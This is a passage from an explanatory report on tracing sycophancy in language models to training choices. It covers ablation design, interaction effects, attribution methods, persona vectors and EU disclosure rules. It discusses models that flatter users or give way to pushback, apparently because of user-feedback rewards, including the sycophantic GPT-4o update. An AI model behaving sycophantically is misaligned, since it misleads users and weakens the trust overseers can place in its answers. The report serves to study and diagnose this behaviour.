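| Ablation results, with several runs and intervals | This choice changes the average rate by about this much, given the rest of the recipe |
| Reruns by an outside party | The same, without relying on the developer's word |

Outsiders can't yet rely on even the top row. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

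A description of the training recipe is most useful for ruling out causes. If a developer never used a user-feedback reward, that reward can't explain its model's sycophancy. But the description needs enough detail to distinguish recipes that have different effects. "We trained on preference pairs" is true of both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, where DPO had opposite effects on capitulation.

Developers can score checkpoints with little extra work, because they only have to test models they have already saved. If sycophancy reached its final level before the stage that used the reward, the reward didn't cause the rise, though it could have kept sycophancy from falling during that stage. The scores can't separate the effects of a single stage's data, objective and length.

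An ablation estimates a training choice's average effect over many runs, but the public usually wants an explanation of one released model. A developer can check whether the average is a good guide to that model by comparing it with the ablation's runs of the full recipe. If those runs have sycophancy rates between 20% and 28% and the released model has a rate of 24%, the model is typical of its recipe, and the average effect is a reasonable guide to what happened. A rate of 40% would need further explanation, such as an unusual seed or a difference between the ablation and the real training run.

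An outside party can check an ablation by picking one arm at random, retraining it from the same checkpoint and scoring it on fresh questions. A single rerun mainly confirms that the arm exists and works as described, and is a weak check on the size of the effect. If five runs average 15% with a standard deviation of 3 points, a sixth run of the same recipe could land between about 6% and 24% without giving much reason for suspicion.

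### What an ablation report should contain

Suppose a developer wants to find out whether a user-feedback reward made its new model sycophantic. A usable report would contain at least the following items. The entries on the right are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The weights saved at the end of SFT, identical for every run |
| Arms | The full recipe, and the full recipe without the feedback reward |
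| Reward difference | Feedback weight of 0.2 in one arm and 0 in the other, with the main reward at 0.8 in both |
| Data difference | None |
| Number of runs | Five per arm, with different seeds |
| Evaluation set | 1,000 conversations chosen before training, covering bare challenges, named wrong answers and opinions |
| Outcomes | Sycophancy, accuracy, abstention and unreadable answers for every run |
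| Failed runs and arms | One full-recipe run collapsed after 300 steps, and the report includes its last scores |

The entry on rewards matters because a developer can "remove" a reward either by leaving the main reward's weight at 0.8 or by raising it to 1 to fill the gap. Raising it may also strengthen the main reward's influence, so the arms would differ in two ways. A developer removing data must similarly choose between training on fewer examples and substituting others.

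A report should give the score of every run, not just the average. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that, near the point where a capability emerges, runs with different seeds can fall into separate clusters of behaviour. If three runs have a sycophancy rate of 8% and two have 24%, the average of 14.4% doesn't describe any of them.

The other outcomes show what the developer gave up to reduce sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues reversed OLMo 3's preference labels, capitulation almost disappeared, but accuracy fell by 17 points. Reporting only the capitulation rate would have made the change look like a clear success.

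Leaving out failed ablations can make chance look like a cause. Suppose a developer runs ten separate ablations of changes that have no effect, with five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. On average, the largest apparent increase would be about 3 points. If the developer published only that ablation, readers would see a plausible cause and would not know about the other nine.

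### Three changes that are worse together

Even a complete set of ablations doesn't divide a rise in sycophancy neatly among its causes. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with every combination of three changes, A, B and C.

| Changes included | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A | 11% |
| B | 11% |
| C | 12% |
| A and B | 14% |
| A and C | 15% |
| B and C | 15% |
| A, B and C | 24% |

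The full update raises sycophancy by 14 points. Here are three ways to calculate how much of that each change contributed, in percentage points.

| Calculation | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the change alone to the old recipe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Remove the change from the full update | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 |
| Shapley average | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 14 |

Adding each change alone shows what would happen if the developer released only that change. The three effects account for only 4 of the 14 points, because most of the rise comes from the changes acting together.

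Removing a change from the full update shows what would have happened if the developer had left it out. Without A, the rate would have been 15% instead of 24%. This is usually what people mean when they ask whether A caused the problem, and what the developer needs to know to fix it. The three effects measured this way add up to 28 points, twice the actual rise, because removing any one change also removes its interactions with the other two.

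Shapley averaging, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, considers every order in which the developer could have added the changes. There are six orders here. A comes first in two of them and adds 1 point each time, comes second in two and adds 3, and comes last in two and adds 9. Its average is

(1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 9 + 9)/6 ≈ 4.3.

The three averages always add up to the total, so they are useful for dividing responsibility for the whole rise. But adding or removing A changes the rate by 1, 3 or 9 points, depending on what else is in the recipe, so A's average of 4.3 doesn't match its effect in any actual recipe.

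A commentator could therefore credit A with 7%, 31% or 64% of the rise, each from a correct calculation. Anyone who attributes a percentage to a training choice needs to state which calculation they used.

If the developer had tested each change only separately before combining them, as OpenAI often does with small changes, it would have seen increases of 1 or 2 points, released the update and been surprised by a 14-point increase. To explain that increase, it would need versions of the combined model that each leave out one change, which separate tests don't produce.

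Random variation makes the small effects even harder to detect. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the difference between two arms extends about 4.4 points either way. That is narrow enough to detect the 9-point effect of removing A, but distinguishing the 1-point effect of adding A alone from zero would take around 70 runs per arm.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten changes would need 1,024 arms. Removing each of the ten in turn needs only 11, including the full update. That smaller set is probably the best place to start when investigating a released model.

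### Smaller models and later starting points

Developers can reduce the cost by running the ablation on a smaller model. According to Biderman and colleagues, developers already use smaller runs to predict a large model's pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text) accurately enough to plan training. Researchers have extended such predictions to some benchmarks, but predicting a bias or a safety-relevant behaviour remains an open problem.

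Honesty effects may not scale smoothly with model size. *The Reasoning Trap* reports that released reasoning models hallucinated tools more than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the increase was far smaller in a very large model than in a small one. An ablation on a small model is more convincing if the developer repeats it at several sizes and the effect stays about the same.

Another option is to keep the full-sized model and branch from a late checkpoint. If each run covers only the last fifth of a training stage, ten runs use about as much compute as two complete ones. There is some evidence that a model's intermediate checkpoints predict its final behavior better than smaller, fully trained models do. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work that found this for memorization, but sycophancy might behave differently.

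A late branch also measures only the effect of a change made late in training. If both arms have trained with a user-feedback reward for most of the stage and one then drops it, the experiment measures how far the model recovers in the time left, which could be much less than the reward's total effect. If neither arm has used the reward before the branch, adding it to one arm could have a larger or smaller effect than using it throughout. Biderman and colleagues note that examples seen later in training influence a model more, so a late branch could exaggerate the effect of a dataset that the real run used early.

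### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Training-data attribution tries to avoid retraining altogether by estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. One simple method follows the training run step by step. Let f be a score for the behaviour, such as the probability that the model gives way in a test conversation, and let L(z) be the training loss on example z. A plain training step on z with learning rate η changes f by approximately

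−η ∇f · ∇L(z),

where ∇ is the gradient, which records how a quantity changes as each weight changes. If the step that reduces the loss on z also makes the model more likely to give way, the result is positive. Adding up the results for every step that used z estimates its total contribution.

This arithmetic treats contributions as additive, so it can miss interactions like the one that produced most of the rise from A, B and C. An example can also rank high because the model saw it later in training, when examples have more influence, rather than because of its content. Some effects don't come from identifiable examples. Filtering OLMo 3's preference data barely reduced its capitulation, apparently because each pair carried only a small part of the signal.

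Reinforcement learning poses a further problem because the model trains on responses it writes during the run. *Don't Blame The Preferences* scored the data for the other training stages but not for reinforcement learning, because developers had released only the prompts and rewards. Yet OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during reinforcement learning. A developer that kept the responses could analyse them, but an outsider can't recover them from the finished model.

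### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues named the technique in 2025. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists contrasting system prompts for building such vectors. For sycophancy, one set of prompts starts by telling the model it is a "Sycophancy assistant", and the other starts by telling it that it is a helpful assistant. The vector is the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two sets. The same method works with a prompt for hallucination.

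Once researchers have a vector, they can measure how strongly each training example activates it, which takes much less compute than retraining. They can also steer the model by adding the vector to its internal activity while it generates text. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf persona vectors rival steering methods designed specifically for sycophancy.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* builds its sycophancy direction in a related way, and its results show what such a direction can and can't establish. The researchers took 450 questions in which the user states an opinion, and gave the model each question once with the answer that agrees and once with the answer that disagrees. Only the final letter differs within each pair. If a(p, c) is the model's internal activity when question p ends with answer c, the direction v is the average of

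a(p, agree) − a(p, disagree).

To score a training example, they averaged the model's activity over the example's text, subtracted the average for all the training data, and measured how far the result pointed along v.

Steering with the direction changed behaviour in all three models, although in OLMo 3 only subtracting it had a clear effect. On 20 prompts about plausible but mistaken beliefs, adding it raised a judge's sycophancy score from 23 to 50 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3. But because steering intervenes on a finished model, it can show that activity along v makes the model more sycophantic but not which training data is responsible.

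The scores for the training data are harder to interpret. The highest-scoring datasets tended to involve personas, named people and words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual, so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. A low score also did not mean that a stage was harmless. Tülu 3's preference data scored almost exactly the same as its average training data, yet agreement with users' opinions rose by 7.2 points during the stage that used it. The researchers describe the scores as suggestive but not causally definitive.

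A vector for one kind of sycophancy may also miss another. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models had no usable direction for giving way under pushback. If larger models are similar, a developer monitoring only a vector built from opinion questions could overlook an increase in giving way under pushback.

These methods are still useful for deciding which ablations to run. If a new dataset strongly activates a sycophancy vector, retraining without that dataset is a sensible first experiment. A low score is a weaker reason to skip that experiment.

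### What companies publish and what regulators can request

Current transparency measures mostly cover the training recipe and the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. But only 9 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several stricter and added new companies, so the fall can't be attributed to greater secrecy alone.

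None of the 100 indicators covers ablations. The closest one covers whether a company evaluates and discloses the impact of its post-training mitigations, which are measures to reduce a model's risks. An ablation would be the best way to measure that impact, but the indicator's definition doesn't require one. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the indicator, but no company published the code and prompts that others would need to reproduce such an evaluation.

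The index also shows how little outsiders know about training recipes. Only about half of the companies disclosed their models' training stages and objectives, a smaller share than in earlier editions. Only IBM released code that would let others train its model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most 3 of the 34 indicators on the data, computation, methods and other resources used to build a model. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed the models theirs derived from, which can include a teacher model.

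The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply, including a form that signatories can complete. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool developed by 13 independent experts.

On the form, a developer describes the main stages of training, the key design choices and what it designed the model to optimize for, in a recommended 400 words. It explains how and why it made the key choices in a recommended 200 more. The developer gives these descriptions to the EU's AI Office or national authorities only on request, and the recipients must keep them confidential. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but doesn't require publication.

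The form has no field for ablations or for honesty scores at intermediate checkpoints. Its example of a training description mentions a dataset of human preferences and the number of passes through it, but not how its responses were produced. Following that example, OLMo 3's developers could describe their preference training without naming the two models that wrote the delta-learning responses.

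Signatories also agree to provide additional information that the AI Office needs for its tasks. The office could perhaps use this commitment to request ablation results that a company already has, if it could show that they were necessary. The commitment does not mention training new models to find out why one is sycophantic.

Other commitments concern behaviour more than causes. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must describe how they intend their models to behave, including how a model should prioritize different instructions. Such a description helps outsiders recognize a failure but not explain it. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had contained too little information about the changes. It promised to explain known limitations when announcing future updates, but this commitment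 also concerns behaviour.

Five companies in the index named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, but outside evaluation doesn't automatically show which training choice caused a difference in honesty. An evaluator who can only query the finished model is no better able to check a cause than any other outsider, even when working inside the company. The evaluator also needs the starting checkpoint, the training logs and enough computing time to rerun at least one arm.

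### Cost and trade secrets

Developers can reasonably object that ablations are expensive. In the index, IBM estimates that Granite 3 8B, a small model, cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searches for good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments.

At that rate, ten pretraining runs, five for each of two arms, would cost $20 million, twice the cost of the whole model. Repeating pretraining even once may be too expensive for a frontier model, so claims about pretraining choices will probably continue to rely on smaller models. Ablating a post-training reward is far more realistic because every arm can start from the same pretrained checkpoint, and developers already run experiments at this stage.

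Developers don't need to ablate every training choice. They could reserve full ablations for a serious rise in dishonesty after a release, or for public claims that a particular training method made their model more honest. If a company advertises the benefit of a method, it is fair to expect it to compare the model with one trained without that method.

Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing a full recipe than to publishing an effect size. A developer could show reviewers the data, reward weights and code under a confidentiality agreement, then publish a statement such as this invented one: "Removing the user-feedback reward lowered sycophancy from 24% to 15%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 4.6 to 13.4 points and five runs per arm." Competitors would learn that the reward exists and roughly how much it affects sycophancy, but not its weight or how the developer processes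 the ratings.

Readers would have to trust the reviewers, so the reviewers would need to be free to publish an unfavourable result. They should also record every planned ablation before seeing any scores and publish how many the developer ran. Otherwise the developer could release only the results that supported its explanation.

The AI Act's confidentiality rules provide a precedent for this kind of review. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and may gain more from openness than a company competing at the frontier. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to hide their training data, but publishing a reward's effect size would not reveal where that data came from.

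Developers would also have to keep the starting checkpoints. Under the Code, signatories retain their documentation for ten years after releasing a model, but nobody can rerun an ablation from a 400-word description. Storing one set of weights from before each major training stage would cost very little compared with training the model, and would allow an investigation even if the dishonest behaviour were discovered years later.
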